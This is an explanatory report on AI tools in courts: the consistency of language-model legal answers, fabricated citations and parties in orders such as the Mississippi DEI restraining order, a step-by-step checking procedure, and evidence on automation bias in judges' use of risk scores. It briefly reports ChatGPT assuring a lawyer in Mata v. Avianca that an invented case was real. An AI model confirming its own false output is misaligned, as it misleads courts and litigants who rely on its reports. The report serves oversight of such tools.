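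Lou and Shin worry that better scores on tidy legal questions will widen this gap, but their experiment doesn't test that, and newer models may also be better at reading untidy questions. Human readers have trouble with lay people's claims too. In an experiment Lou and Shin cite, retired judges rated these claims lower overall than lawyers' claims, without knowing who had written each one. A court could measure the problem by having a lawyer rewrite past filings from self-represented people, without adding or removing any material fact, and checking whether the tool treats both versions alike.

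### How far the results apply to newer models

The strongest evidence on recent models comes from the studies of irrelevant and decisive facts, which tested GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. The tests of repeated and reworded questions used models released in 2024 or earlier, and Lou and Shin tested small versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. None of these experiments covers the GPT-5.6 or Claude 5.5 families, which Huang and colleagues tested on superseded law. Repeating the experiments would be fairly easy, because Blair-Stanek and Van Durme published their questions and code, as did Servantez and colleagues. The comparison of language models with judges already has a follow-up on GPT-5.

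### Judges are inconsistent too

Defenders of these tools can fairly point out that judges also disagree with each other. All 500 of Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's cases had a dissent. They also mention James Shull, a judge whom Virginia's supreme court removed from the bench for settling a child custody question by tossing a coin. Unstable answers count against a tool only if the people it would assist or replace do better, which can be tested by giving both the same case.

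Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, repeated on GPT-4o an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 federal judges. The case was a simulated war crimes appeal, which CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025) traces to a real prosecution at the Yugoslavia tribunal. Versions of the case differed in how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. Sympathy did affect the judges' decisions, at least at the margins, according to *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's report on a lecture Posner gave in April 2026.

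In the follow-up, researchers asked GPT-5 and 61 federal judges which jurisdiction's law applied to a car accident in which a passenger was hurt while a friend was driving. Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?* reports that the researchers varied how sympathetic the parties were, where the accident happened, and whether the law was a firm rule or a looser standard. GPT-5 was right every time, while the judges were inconsistent and some made mistakes of fact or law.

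GPT-5's perfect consistency does not contradict Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's findings. The law supplied a correct answer to the accident question, whereas the 500 appeals had divided experienced judges. Even if GPT-5 is generally more stable than earlier models, its record on questions with a clear legal answer is weak evidence of how consistently it would decide contested ones.

People disagree more about what the judges' response to sympathy means. A Washington Post column, which the law school excerpts in *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, suggests that it shows either their fallibility or their superior wisdom, and that these may be the same thing. The case for fallibility is that two defendants with the same legal position should get the same result, even if one has a sadder story or a lawyer who tells it better.

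Posner and Saran disagree. In a passage quoted by Norton (2025), a bankruptcy judge in Kansas City, they argue that judges' ability to depart from a rule when following it would produce a bad outcome is a strength. They add that GPT-4o decided much as law students had in the earlier experiment, so it must be a worse judge than the professionals unless students are better judges than professionals.

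The argument about students is weak. Professionals may be better than students at most of a judge's work and still be wrong to let a war criminal's charm affect an appeal. Posner argues more convincingly in his lecture that models learn from published opinions, which give the official reasons for decisions and may omit what actually persuaded the judge. A model trained on these opinions could learn the rules but not when to bend them. He expects judges to stay and, for close calls, wants "a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it".

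Neither experiment can settle the dispute, because sympathy was supposed to be irrelevant in both. A model that ignores it passes a should-not-change test but may still fail to recognise a case that the law itself treats as exceptional. Suppose the rule on returns lets a court extend the 14 days for good reason, and Ms Khan wrote on day 15 because she had been in hospital. A tool that refuses her without considering an extension has misapplied the rule rather than applied it strictly. If the rule gives no power to extend, Posner and Saran's critics would want the judge to refuse her as well.

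GPT-5.2's results on Chinese criminal law suggest that models still make the first kind of mistake. It often failed to adjust when a new fact, such as a defendant's surrender, made another provision apply. A court that wants a tool for its strict rule-following should therefore check that the tool also applies the exceptions written into the rules.

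## Checking machine-drafted text before it enters the court record

A language model's draft of a court order can contain false citations, quotations or statements about the case file, even when it reaches the right result. A clerk can find most of these errors before the court issues the order. After that, the parties have to obey it, and lawyers in other cases may cite it.

### Why language models invent citations

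Nearly every American case citation has the same parts: two names, a volume number, a series of reports, a page, a court and a year. Language models are trained on a huge number of these citations, so they learn the pattern far better than they learn any single case. Nothing checks whether the names and numbers they generate belong to a real case.

One federal court order cited a case that does not exist, Cousins v. School Bd. of City of Norfolk, 503 F.2d 422 (4th Cir. 1974). The details of the citation fit together well. F.2d is a real series of reports, people often sued school boards over segregation in the 1970s, and federal appeals from Norfolk, Virginia, go to the Fourth Circuit. The citation even pointed to particular pages. A lawyer who knows the field might therefore find it more convincing than a lay reader would.

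Retrieval reduces this problem, because a model that has found a real judgment can copy its citation. But if the search finds nothing useful, the model may fill the gap from its training data. It may also find the right judgment but present the losing side's argument as the court's ruling, or retrieve five cases and attribute a correct statement of law to the wrong one. In the test of overruled precedents, models misread judgments even though they had the full text.

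Asking the model to confirm its own citation doesn't help, because the confirmation comes from the same process as the citation and so isn't independent evidence. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case that made the problem famous, a lawyer asked ChatGPT whether a case it had supplied was real, and it answered yes. The judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

### Which check catches which error

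| Error in the draft | Check that catches it | Checks that can miss it |
|---|---|---|
| The cited case does not exist | Look it up in a law-report database and compare the names, court and year | Asking the model, or reading the draft for plausibility |
| The case exists but does not contain the quotation | Search the judgment for the exact words | Looking up the citation |
| The case exists but does not support the point | Read the relevant passage and the outcome | Looking up the citation, or searching for the quoted words |
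| The draft misstates the case file | Compare it with the complaint, the docket and the exhibits | Any check of legal authorities |

Each check has to be thorough. A made-up citation can lead to a real page from a different case, so a clerk who confirms only that the page exists will miss the error. A clerk who checks only the wording of a quotation may not notice that it comes from a dissent.

A withdrawn opinion from New Jersey shows how little the first check covers. On 30 June 2025, federal judge Julien Neals refused to dismiss a shareholder suit against the drug company CorMedix. According to ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes*, a defence lawyer sent the court a list of errors on 22 July, and Neals withdrew the opinion the next day. Grassley (2025), who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to Neals that the opinion attributed statements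 to the defendants that they say they never made, quoted words that the cited decisions do not contain, and misstated the outcomes of some cited cases.

None of these involves a non-existent case. A clerk who confirmed only that every cited case existed could have approved the whole opinion.

Neals wrote to the federal courts' administrative office that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission and that his chambers had released the decision by mistake. Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings* reports that in his corrected opinion, issued in late August, Neals again refused to dismiss the suit. The errors may therefore not have affected the result, though a judge may also find it easier to reach a result he has already announced.

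### The Mississippi restraining order

That second possibility worried the appeals court in *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch*, the case with the most detailed public account of false text passing through a judge's chambers. In 2025 a Mississippi law, H.B. 1193, restricted diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes in public schools and colleges. Teachers, students, parents and organisations sued, and on 20 July Henry Wingate, a federal judge, issued a temporary restraining order blocking the law.

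In a letter three months later, Wingate (2025) explained that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool that writes answers from the pages it finds, "to synthesize publicly available information on the docket". The resulting early draft went onto the docket without the usual reviews, which include cite-checking software. He called this "a lapse in human oversight".

Most of the known errors concerned the case file. Arrington (2026) reports in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* that the order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties, including the Mississippi Library Association, and two defendants, both officials, whom nobody had sued. It attributed to H.B. 1193 four phrases that the law does not contain, such as "critical race theory", and claimed without evidence that three universities had already cancelled programmes because of the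 law. It relied on declarations (written statements of evidence) from four people who, the appeals court wrote, "may not even exist". Someone comparing the order with the complaint could have found the false plaintiffs in a few minutes.

The state's lawyers found the errors and asked for clarification on 22 July. The next day Wingate replaced the original order on the docket with a corrected one, also dated 20 July. When the state asked for an explanation, he declined to give one. ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted'* reports that he relied on a procedural rule that lets judges correct clerical mistakes. He also refused to restore the original to the docket. Ropes & Gray, a law firm that tracks court rulings on AI, quotes his view that the court need not "preserve superseded orders containing clerical errors once corrected".

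Wingate explained in his letter that he did not want anyone, particularly people without lawyers, to cite the flawed version in a later case. That is a sensible concern, but a notice at the top of the old order would have dealt with it and kept the evidence public. The appeals judges could read the original only because the state had attached a copy to a motion.

The corrected order still cited the non-existent *Cousins* case. Mississippi Today, a news site, searched for the case that July and could not find it. *"Federal Judge's Order" "Lists Incorrect Parties"* (2025), a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, repeated the point on 30 July. In August Wingate granted a longer-lasting preliminary injunction, finding in *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch* (2025) that H.B. 1193 conflicted with the First Amendment. The injunction incorporated the corrected restraining order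 by reference, and so included the false citation. His October letter describes the repairs and the new safeguards but does not mention *Cousins*.

According to the appeals court's opinion, quoted at length in Hot Air's *Most Epic Benchslap Ever* (2026), the citation came to light at oral argument. The argument took place on 31 August 2026, thirteen months after a news site had reported the problem. The judge's staff probably corrected the errors the state had listed but did not recheck the rest of the order.

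### What the Fifth Circuit decided

Ten days before the argument, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Mississippi, told the lawyers to be ready to discuss reassigning the case to another judge. MyJoyOnline's *US appeals court considers reassigning case from judge over AI use* quotes the court's reason: "especially in light of the use of AI by the district court". Brewer (2026) reports in *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand* that one judge asked at the argument whether the panel could be confident that made-up citations had not swayed the decision.

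On 22 October the three-judge panel vacated the injunction and ordered the case reassigned to a different judge. It imposed no sanction and did not decide whether H.B. 1193 is constitutional, according to Robinson (2026), in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties*. The panel relied on Wingate's explanation of how the errors arose.

Much of the opinion concerns legal mistakes that may have had nothing to do with AI. Under the Supreme Court's 2024 *Moody* decision, a court asked to strike down a whole law under the First Amendment must first work out everything the law covers, then ask whether its unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. Stieber (2026) reports in *Appeals Court Allows Mississippi Ban On DEI, Removes Judge Over AI Use* that the panel faulted Wingate for treating this test as satisfied because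 the plaintiffs had named books and programmes "arguably on the chopping block". He had cited only two cases for his conclusion that the law violated the First Amendment.

The National Law Review's *LEGAL ANALYSIS SO POOR THAT IT HARDLY DESERVES THE LABEL* (2026) reprints the criticism that the judge accepted the plaintiffs' claims "with barely a glance at the arguments of the defendants". PJ Media's *October's Dishonorable Judicial Conduct Award Goes to a DEI Judge* (2026), a hostile column, quotes the panel's view that he got the law of injunctions "completely backwards".

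Correcting the party list and deleting *Cousins* would not have fixed any of this. The plaintiffs would probably have lost the injunction anyway, so it is misleading to blame the loss on an AI tool.

The false material mattered more to the reassignment. Jerry Smith, who wrote the opinion, pointed out that Wingate had removed the invented facts without explaining why the order could stand without them. Smith thought the embarrassment might also tempt Wingate to prove that his first view had been right. He suggested, as a charitable guess, that Wingate's "AI agent" might have been what manipulated the law. In his letter, Wingate admitted AI use only in the July order.

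Wingate wrote that by "clerical" he meant failures to confirm information, as opposed to errors in core legal reasoning. That fits some of the errors, such as the wrong list of plaintiffs, which does not change what the First Amendment requires. But a restraining order depends on evidence that someone will suffer harm without it, and the missing declarations and cancelled programmes were supposed to be that evidence, so the description fits them poorly.

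The panel agreed on the result but not on the reasons. Catharina Haynes, the third judge, joined only the final paragraph, which vacates the injunction and reassigns the case. According to the Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Federal appeals court clears way for Mississippi schools to enforce DEI ban*, the plaintiffs had several weeks to ask for a rehearing, and the law would take effect seven days after the deadline passed or the court refused. There seem to be no news reports of a petition since, though a routine filing might not attract any.

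Wingate now requires a second clerk to review every draft independently, and his staff print every cited case from Westlaw, a legal database, and attach the printouts to the final draft. The printing rule would have caught the *Cousins* citation, because there would have been nothing to print. It would not have caught the extra plaintiffs, and it catches a misdescribed case only if somebody reads the printout. The second clerk could catch both errors if the review includes reading the complaint and if automation bias affects the second reader less than the first.

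### Other rulings and filings

Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports that an Oklahoma state judge told an investigator that he had used ChatGPT for research and that an order he drafted cited two non-existent cases. In Quebec, a court annulled an arbitration award that cited non-existent authorities.

Invented cases can also reach a judgment through lawyers' filings. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fourth Circuit Publicly Admonishes Lawyer* (2026) reprints a ruling on Eric Nwaubani, who represented the plaintiff in an employment appeal. The judges noticed that a case in his opening brief did not exist and ordered him to file a revised brief. His reply brief then cited two more non-existent cases.

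Nwaubani denied using generative AI. He told the court that he had used LexisNexis, Westlaw and Google, and that he had meant to cite other cases with similar names. One of these was about an injury at a horse farm, which had very little to do with employment discrimination. The court publicly admonished him in March 2026. It could easily confirm that the three cases did not exist, but it is much harder for anyone outside a lawyer's office to find out where such citations came from.

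In both New Jersey and Mississippi, the losing side's lawyers found the errors, and they had a strong incentive to look. Courts cannot count on the parties to catch such errors. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, both sides filed invented citations. A tenant without a lawyer is also unlikely to have access to a legal database, so if the landlord's brief cites a case that doesn't exist, the court may be the only one able to notice.

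Legal researcher Damien Charlotin's public database of cases involving AI hallucinations had about 1,600 entries in June 2026. This is good evidence that the problem is widespread and that the early scandals did not end it. But the count leaves out invented citations that nobody caught, as well as errors that no court or journalist wrote about or that nobody reported to Charlotin.

The count also cannot give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepared with AI. If those 1,600 cases came from one million AI-assisted filings, the rate of detected problems would be 0.16%; with ten million, it would be 0.016%. A rising total could mean that the tools are getting worse, that more people use them, or that judges have started checking. Attributing errors to AI is also uncertain, as Nwaubani's denial shows. In another Mississippi case that Ropes & Gray describe,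 the judge suggested that a woman without a lawyer had deliberately made up precedents when she couldn't find real ones.

### How often research tools get it wrong

An error rate requires a test in which somebody checks every answer. The best-known test of commercial legal research products, published in 2024 as *Hallucination-Free?* by Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford, is now mainly of historical interest. In it, retrieval-based products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated in between 17% and 33% of their answers. The researchers counted wrong statements of law and real sources that did not support the claim as hallucinations, so these figures are not rates of invented cases. Some of the questions were also deliberately difficult.

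Vendors have since changed their models and search systems, so a court should not apply the 2024 percentages to a product it buys now. Newer models still make mistakes even when they have the right documents. In the German test, ChatGPT-5.1 did so on 17% of questions about recent amendments. However, that test graded legal answers from a research system, not citations from a commercial product.

A court can measure the citation error rate of the product it uses by having a clerk check every citation in a sample of drafts. The rate should be calculated per citation, because even a small rate can affect many orders. If 1% of citations are wrong and the errors are independent, a draft with 20 citations has an 18% chance of containing at least one wrong citation (1 − 0.99²⁰). If 3% are wrong, the chance is 46%.

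If a clerk checks 100 citations and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. The clerk would have to check about 300 without finding an error to lower that limit to 1%. The sample should include obscure areas of law. A low measured error rate is a reason to expect fewer corrections, but it doesn't justify skipping the checks on an order that decides someone's rights.

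### A checking procedure

The steps below start with the quickest checks, so that a clerk can reject a bad draft before spending hours on it.

1. Mark the draft as unchecked, and save it with the request and the documents that the tool received. Wingate and Neals both blamed the release of a decision that had not gone through their usual review. The filing system should refuse any order that still carries the mark, and only a named person who has finished the remaining steps should be able to remove it.

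2. Compare every statement about the case with the file. This covers the parties, dates, evidence and procedural history, as well as any words the draft attributes to a witness. The clerk should work from the original documents, because a summary by the same tool could repeat the same mistake.

3. Look up every authority in a law-report database, and compare the names, number, court and year. If one does not exist, the clerk should treat the whole draft as suspect and resist the temptation to find a similar-sounding replacement. Nwaubani's replacements had almost nothing to do with his client's appeal. The legal point needs fresh research, and it may turn out to be wrong.

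4. Search for each quotation in the official text, including quotations from statutes. The clerk should note whether the words belong to the majority, a dissent or one of the parties.

5. Read the passage that the draft relies on and enough of the judgment to know who won and why. The clerk should then write the supporting sentence beside the citation. If no sentence supports the point, the citation has to go. This is also the time to check whether a later court has overruled the case, and whether the cited version of a statute applied on the relevant date.

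6. Look for what the draft leaves out. The clerk lists each side's main arguments from the briefs and finds the place where the draft answers them. A draft can have perfect citations and still ignore the defendant's best point, which no citation check will reveal.

7. If an error comes to light after the court has issued the order, recheck the whole order and every later order that incorporates it. The court should keep the original available with a clear warning, say what has changed, and explain whether the result still stands without the false material.

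### What checking costs

The table gives the estimated time to check a draft with 20 authorities, 10 quotations and 30 statements about the file. The minutes are illustrative assumptions, and a court should replace them with its own figures.

| Check | Items | Minutes each | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements about the file | 30 | 2 | 60 |
| Whether each authority exists | 20 | 1 | 20 |
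| Quotations | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| Whether each authority supports the point | 20 | 8 | 160 |
| **Total** | | | **260** |

Suppose a clerk needs 10 hours to research and write an order by hand, but only 3 hours to produce and edit a draft with the tool. The tool appears to save 7 hours, but that excludes the time needed to check the order. If the clerk wrote the order by hand, checking it might take only 80 minutes, because the clerk has already read the cases and the file. Checking the tool's draft might take 4 hours 20 minutes, because the clerk still has to read them. The total is then 11 hours 20 minutes by hand and 7 hours 20 minutes with the tool, a saving of 4 hours.

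The time saving can disappear when an order is easier to write. If the clerk could write the order by hand in 4 hours and the tool cuts this to 1 hour, both methods take 5 hours 20 minutes once the same checks are included. An order with the same structure but only three authorities would still be quicker with the tool, because reading the authorities takes most of the checking time.

Reading the authorities is also the step a busy clerk is most likely to skip. Confirming that all 20 authorities exist takes 20 minutes and would have caught the problem in *Cousins*, but it would have missed the misstated outcomes in New Jersey. Reading a sample is a weak substitute. If one of the 20 authorities does not support the point, a clerk who reads five at random has a 25% chance of finding it. If two are bad, the chance of finding at least one is about 45%.

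A better way to save time is for the clerk to find and read the authorities first, then give the tool those texts and tell it to cite nothing else. The clerk still has to check the draft against them, but already knows what each case decided, and any unfamiliar name is immediately suspicious.

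## Keeping the human decision-maker independent of the tool

Human review helps only if the reviewer is prepared to find the tool wrong, whether a clerk is checking a draft or a judge is reading a risk score. Courts and vendors often answer worries about automation by saying that a person makes the final decision. Brazil's rules on generated text and the American Arbitration Association's fact sheet both rely on this assurance. A party who receives it knows who signs the decision, but not how often that person notices a mistake.

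### What human review can achieve

Suppose a tool is wrong in 5% of cases and a reviewer catches 70% of its errors. Out of 10,000 cases, 500 start out wrong, the reviewer corrects 350, and 150 (1.5%) stay wrong. That is a big improvement, but it assumes that the reviewer never spoils a correct answer. If *e* is the tool's error rate, *c* the share of errors the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of correct answers the reviewer wrongly changes, the final error rate is

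*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*.

With *f* at 2%, the final rate is 3.4%. If *f* is above about 3.7%, the court would do better without the review.

The average can also hide where the remaining errors fall. In the next example, also with made-up figures, half of the tool's errors come from the 5% of cases that are unusual, and the reviewer is worse at spotting these errors.

| | Routine cases | Unusual cases | All cases |
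|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Wrong before review | 250 | 250 | 500 |
| Share of errors caught | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| Wrong after review | 25 (0.3%) | 125 (25%) | 150 (1.5%) |

The reviewer still catches 70% of all errors, but one in four unusual cases is decided wrongly. If a new statute makes 20% of the caseload unusual and nothing else changes, 5.2% of decisions will be wrong after review, which is slightly worse than the tool's original error rate without review.

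### Why reviewers miss errors

People tend to stay close to the first number or answer they see, even when it is irrelevant, which psychologists call anchoring. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) cites experiments in which rigged dice led to longer or shorter sentences on identical facts.

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) describes a less artificial example, a 2012 study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl. They looked at cases in which somebody had miscalculated the sentence that official guidelines recommended. Judges were free to depart from the recommendations, but mistakenly high or low ones still affected the sentences.

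An anchored reviewer may also search less carefully for contrary evidence. If a draft states that a tenant replied too late, the clerk might find a late letter in the file and stop there, missing an earlier email. This is confirmation bias. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of human and automated decisions, lists several studies of it in its survey of research on jurors and judges.

Time pressure makes both problems worse. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) studied debt claims in the Los Angeles Superior Court. When a debtor doesn't respond, the claimant can ask for a default judgment, and court staff check whether the paperwork meets more than a dozen legal requirements. The researchers estimate that the court's attorneys spend four minutes on each case, which is less than five seconds per page for an average file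 of about 55 pages.

In an audit of 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment, 4% had a major defect that should have prevented judgment altogether. In 10%, the sum should have been smaller, and in 32%, the court should first have required the claimant to correct the papers. The court had reviewed these files manually, so human review was already letting many errors through. A good tool might help, but an attorney with four minutes might read only the tool's recommendation.

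### Advice without new information in Kentucky

A judge may also find it safer to agree with the tool. If she releases a man against its advice and he then commits a robbery, she will have to explain why she ignored the warning, whereas if it had recommended release, she could put part of the blame on it.

Albright tested this idea on bail decisions in Kentucky from 2011 to 2013. Until June 2011, judges saw each defendant's predicted risk but no recommendation. After that, predictions of low or moderate risk came with a recommendation not to require money bail. High-risk defendants still got no recommendation, so they served as a comparison group.

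After the recommendation was introduced, decisions not to require money bail rose by 10 to 15 percentage points for low- and moderate-risk defendants, an increase of about 50%. Judges already had the prediction, so the recommendation should have changed nothing if they used the tool only for information. Albright found a similar relative increase among defendants just below the line between moderate and high risk, after allowing for differences at that line before the change.

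These results are consistent with judges using the recommendation as protection from blame. But the recommendation came from the state legislature, so some judges may have been doing what lawmakers wanted. Either way, advice can change decisions without giving the judge any new information about the defendant.

Much of the change did not last. The Intercept (2020) reports that release without bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months, according to a 2018 study by the law professor Megan Stevenson, but that more than half of the gain had disappeared by the start of 2016. Albright found that Black defendants benefited less than white defendants with the same score, mainly because judges who saw more Black defendants responded less to the advice.

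### A trial that hid the score from the judge

The best evidence on how much a score influences decisions comes from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing, a judge decides whether to require cash bail or accept a signature bond, which means release without a deposit. The trial used the Public Safety Assessment, and a formula converted its scores into a recommendation for cash bail or a signature bond. The trial assigned cases for 30 months between 2017 and 2019, according to *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025). A court employee numbered the cases in order of arrival, and the case number determined whether the judge saw the score.

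Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed 1,891 of these cases in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024). The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

| | Score hidden | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Tool recommended cash bail | 36.5% | 35.3% |
| Judge required cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |

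The judge's decision matched the tool's recommendation in about 70% of cases even when the judge could not see it. Showing the judge the score raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0), to 75.5%. A court that knew only the 75.5% figure might conclude that its judges were deferring to the tool, when most of the agreement would have happened anyway.

The trial also gets around the problem that courts never learn how jailed defendants would have behaved. The researchers count two kinds of error, accepting a signature bond from someone who then misbehaves (by missing court, for example) and requiring cash bail from someone who would have behaved well on a signature bond. Let *b* be the share of defendants who get cash bail, *m* the share who get a signature bond and misbehave, and *q* the unknown share who would misbehave if everyone got a signature bond. Then *q* −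 *m* of the defendants got cash bail and would have misbehaved without it, so the judge required it needlessly from the remaining *b* − (*q* − *m*). The total error rate is

*m* + *b* − (*q* − *m*) = 2*m* + *b* − *q*.

Because the case number determined who saw a score, *q* should be about the same in both groups, so subtracting one error rate from the other cancels it out. For instance, if cash bail stayed at 25% and *m* fell from 14% to 13%, showing the score would have cut the error rate by 2 percentage points.

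Showing the judge the score made no significant difference to the judge's accuracy, whether the outcome was missing court, a new crime or a new violent crime. Automatically following the recommendation would have been worse than leaving the decision to the judge, and would have led to more needless cash bail, especially for non-white defendants. The judge had information that the score lacked, including a police officer's sworn account of the incident and sometimes the defence lawyer's description of the defendant's job and family. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) lists these sources but does not isolate their effect.

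The comparison between the judge and the tool depends on how one weighs two kinds of error. For missed hearings, the judge alone did better than the tool alone if needless cash bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as wrongly accepting a signature bond. Below that ratio, the comparison is inconclusive. The researchers tried ratios from 0.01 to 100 and found none at which the tool alone was clearly better.

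These interim results come from one county and cover about 40% of the trial's cases, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them as an illustration of their method. The results suggest that the judge stayed largely independent of the tool and that the county gained little accuracy from it.

### Ignoring a score or following it selectively

Over-reliance is probably not the main problem in New York City. In the 2021–2023 arraignments that Goh and colleagues studied, the city's tool recommended release on recognizance for 88% of people. The table shows how often judges' decisions matched the tool's recommendations.

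| Charge | Released when the tool advised it | Not released this way when the tool advised against it |
|---|---|---|
| Violent felony | 30% | 96% |
| Nonviolent felony | 51% | 89% |
| Misdemeanour | 83% | 75% |

In felony cases, judges' decisions matched strict advice much more often than lenient advice. Judges set bail or ordered detention in 41% of the violent felony cases where the tool recommended release on recognizance. But of the people they did release in these cases, 92% attended every hearing.

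It is unclear how often judges looked at the recommendation. Goh and colleagues point out that judges may agree with it by coincidence, and the Dane County trial shows how common such agreement can be. Some departures from the recommendation may also have a legal basis. Since 2022, New York law has required judges to consider any history of using or possessing a firearm, which may partly explain why they followed only 11% of release recommendations in violent felony cases involving weapons.

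When judges ignore a sound score, defendants lose the consistency it was supposed to provide. Among defendants charged with nonviolent felonies and recommended for release, 72% were released in the Bronx, compared with about 40% in Manhattan. In violent felony cases with the same recommendation, judges set bail or ordered detention for 44% of Black defendants and 29% of white defendants.

Virginia's judges also departed from their tool, but sometimes for more defensible reasons. In the early 2000s the state added a risk score to its sentencing guidelines so that courts could keep low-risk nonviolent offenders out of jail. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared people just on either side of the cut-off. Those who narrowly qualified for a recommendation against incarceration were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than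 those who narrowly missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But judges followed fewer than half of these recommendations.

The score gave young people higher risk ratings, but judges often treated youth as a reason for leniency. After the state adopted the tool, young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants'. It would have risen by 15 points if judges had always followed the tool. A 19-year-old may be both more likely to reoffend and less to blame, and the score measures only the risk of reoffending. Someone who thinks sentencing should only prevent future crime will still see the judges' leniency as a failure to use the tool properly.

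The researchers found no evidence that the tool changed racial disparities across the state. In the courts that responded to it most, however, the gap between Black and white defendants grew, partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges were more lenient towards white defendants with the same score. In the version published in 2024, Stevenson and Doleac conclude that the tool produced no detectable gain in public safety and no reduction in incarceration.

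Judges can also use scores to manage the pressures of their job. Esthappan (2025), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, interviewed judges in four large American criminal courts and found that they used scores strategically. This may be unfair even if the score is accurate. If a judge cites high scores to justify detention but disregards low ones, a defendant can be wrongly detained because the tool scored them too high or because the judge mistakenly disregarded a low score.

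### Experiments with language models

Two experiments from 2026 tested language models on court work. Worledge and colleagues built an assistant for the Los Angeles default judgments. It recommends whether to find each of seven requirements met and highlights the supporting passages in the claimant's papers. They had 66 law students review cases with or without it.

With the assistant, students were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster, averaged across requirements. The gains were largest when they had to search many documents. In those cases, errors fell by up to 62% and time by up to 34%. The students had more time than court staff do, so the researchers consider the test conservative. Hurried staff might gain more, but they might also open fewer of the highlighted passages.

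These averages combine correct and incorrect recommendations. To measure automation bias, a court piloting such an assistant should separately report how reviewers performed when the assistant was wrong, and compare that with how unaided reviewers performed on the same cases.

Worledge and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment with 206 law students, in which AI highlighting of legal complaints cut the time needed by 30% with no measured loss of quality. AI summaries of the complaints saved no time and did not improve the work. This may be because readers using highlights are already looking at the original text, while careful readers of a summary still have to check it against the original.

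In the second experiment, reported in *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 working trial judges in Pakistan to three groups. One group got JudgeGPT, an assistant that retrieves Pakistani statutes and judgments, with training on how to use it. Another got JudgeGPT with a general course on law and technology, and the rest got only the general course. The researchers estimate that a district with the median share of judges in the first group resolved 1,848 more cases a year, an increase of 6.3%. Appeals fell slightly.

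Judges with the specific training sent an average of 212 requests, compared with 25 for those with the general course, according to Telkom University's *Pakistani Judges Give Their Verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026). The specific training also shifted their requests towards improving and summarising text and away from open-ended legal questions, whose answers are harder to verify.

The evidence on quality is weaker. GPT-5-mini compared judgments by the same judge from before and after training and rated the later one higher 59% of the time. Two lawyers who reviewed 90 pairs agreed with it 70.6% of the time, close to their 73% agreement with each other. But a language model may rate prose higher when another language model has polished it, and parties might not appeal an error they don't notice. Neither experiment measures how often judges catch false statements in orders drafted by a language model.

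### How to make review more independent

The best-supported remedy is to make the tool's output easy to check. Worledge and colleagues cite research in which free-form explanations made people more likely to accept incorrect recommendations, while explanations that let people check a recommendation against the evidence reduced over-reliance. A draft that states "the debt is within the limitation period" should therefore link to the payment date in the bank record rather than rely on an explanation of the model's reasoning.

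A court can also show judges a prediction without a recommendation. The Kentucky results suggest that this would weaken the tool's influence, but that is not always an improvement. In Kentucky, it would probably have meant more money bail for low-risk defendants.

None of these court experiments tested whether judges do better when they decide before seeing the output. The argument for deciding first is that judges cannot anchor on an answer they have not seen. The judge would write down a provisional decision and the main reason for it, then open the output and record any change. This would also give the court a record of how often the tool changes decisions, which New York lacks.

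To decide before seeing a drafted order, however, a judge must read the briefs first, which takes up some of the time the tool was meant to save. A court could require this only for decisions such as detention or child custody. Where a second clerk reviews drafts, as in Judge Wingate's chambers since the Mississippi order, that clerk could read the complaint before the draft with little extra work.

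The case for asking judges to give reasons is mostly theoretical. If a court requires written reasons only when a judge departs from the tool's recommendation, agreeing becomes the easier choice. China's FaXin system further discourages disagreement by reporting departures to a supervisor. Requiring a one-sentence reason either way would even out the effort. That reason should name a fact from the file, since a judge can write "I agree with the assessment" without thinking about the case.

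Displaying uncertainty should help a judge decide how much weight to give a score. Virginia's sex-offender tool gave only a ranking, with no estimate of how likely anyone was to reoffend. Even under ideal conditions, Stevenson and Doleac could explain less than 3% of the variation in reoffending among nonviolent offenders. "Of 100 people with this score, 62 attended every hearing" is more informative than "medium risk". For a language model, the court could run the same question several times and show whether the answers differ. But if the model applied the wrong version of a statute every time, its answers would agree, and the resulting display of high confidence could make the reviewer less careful.

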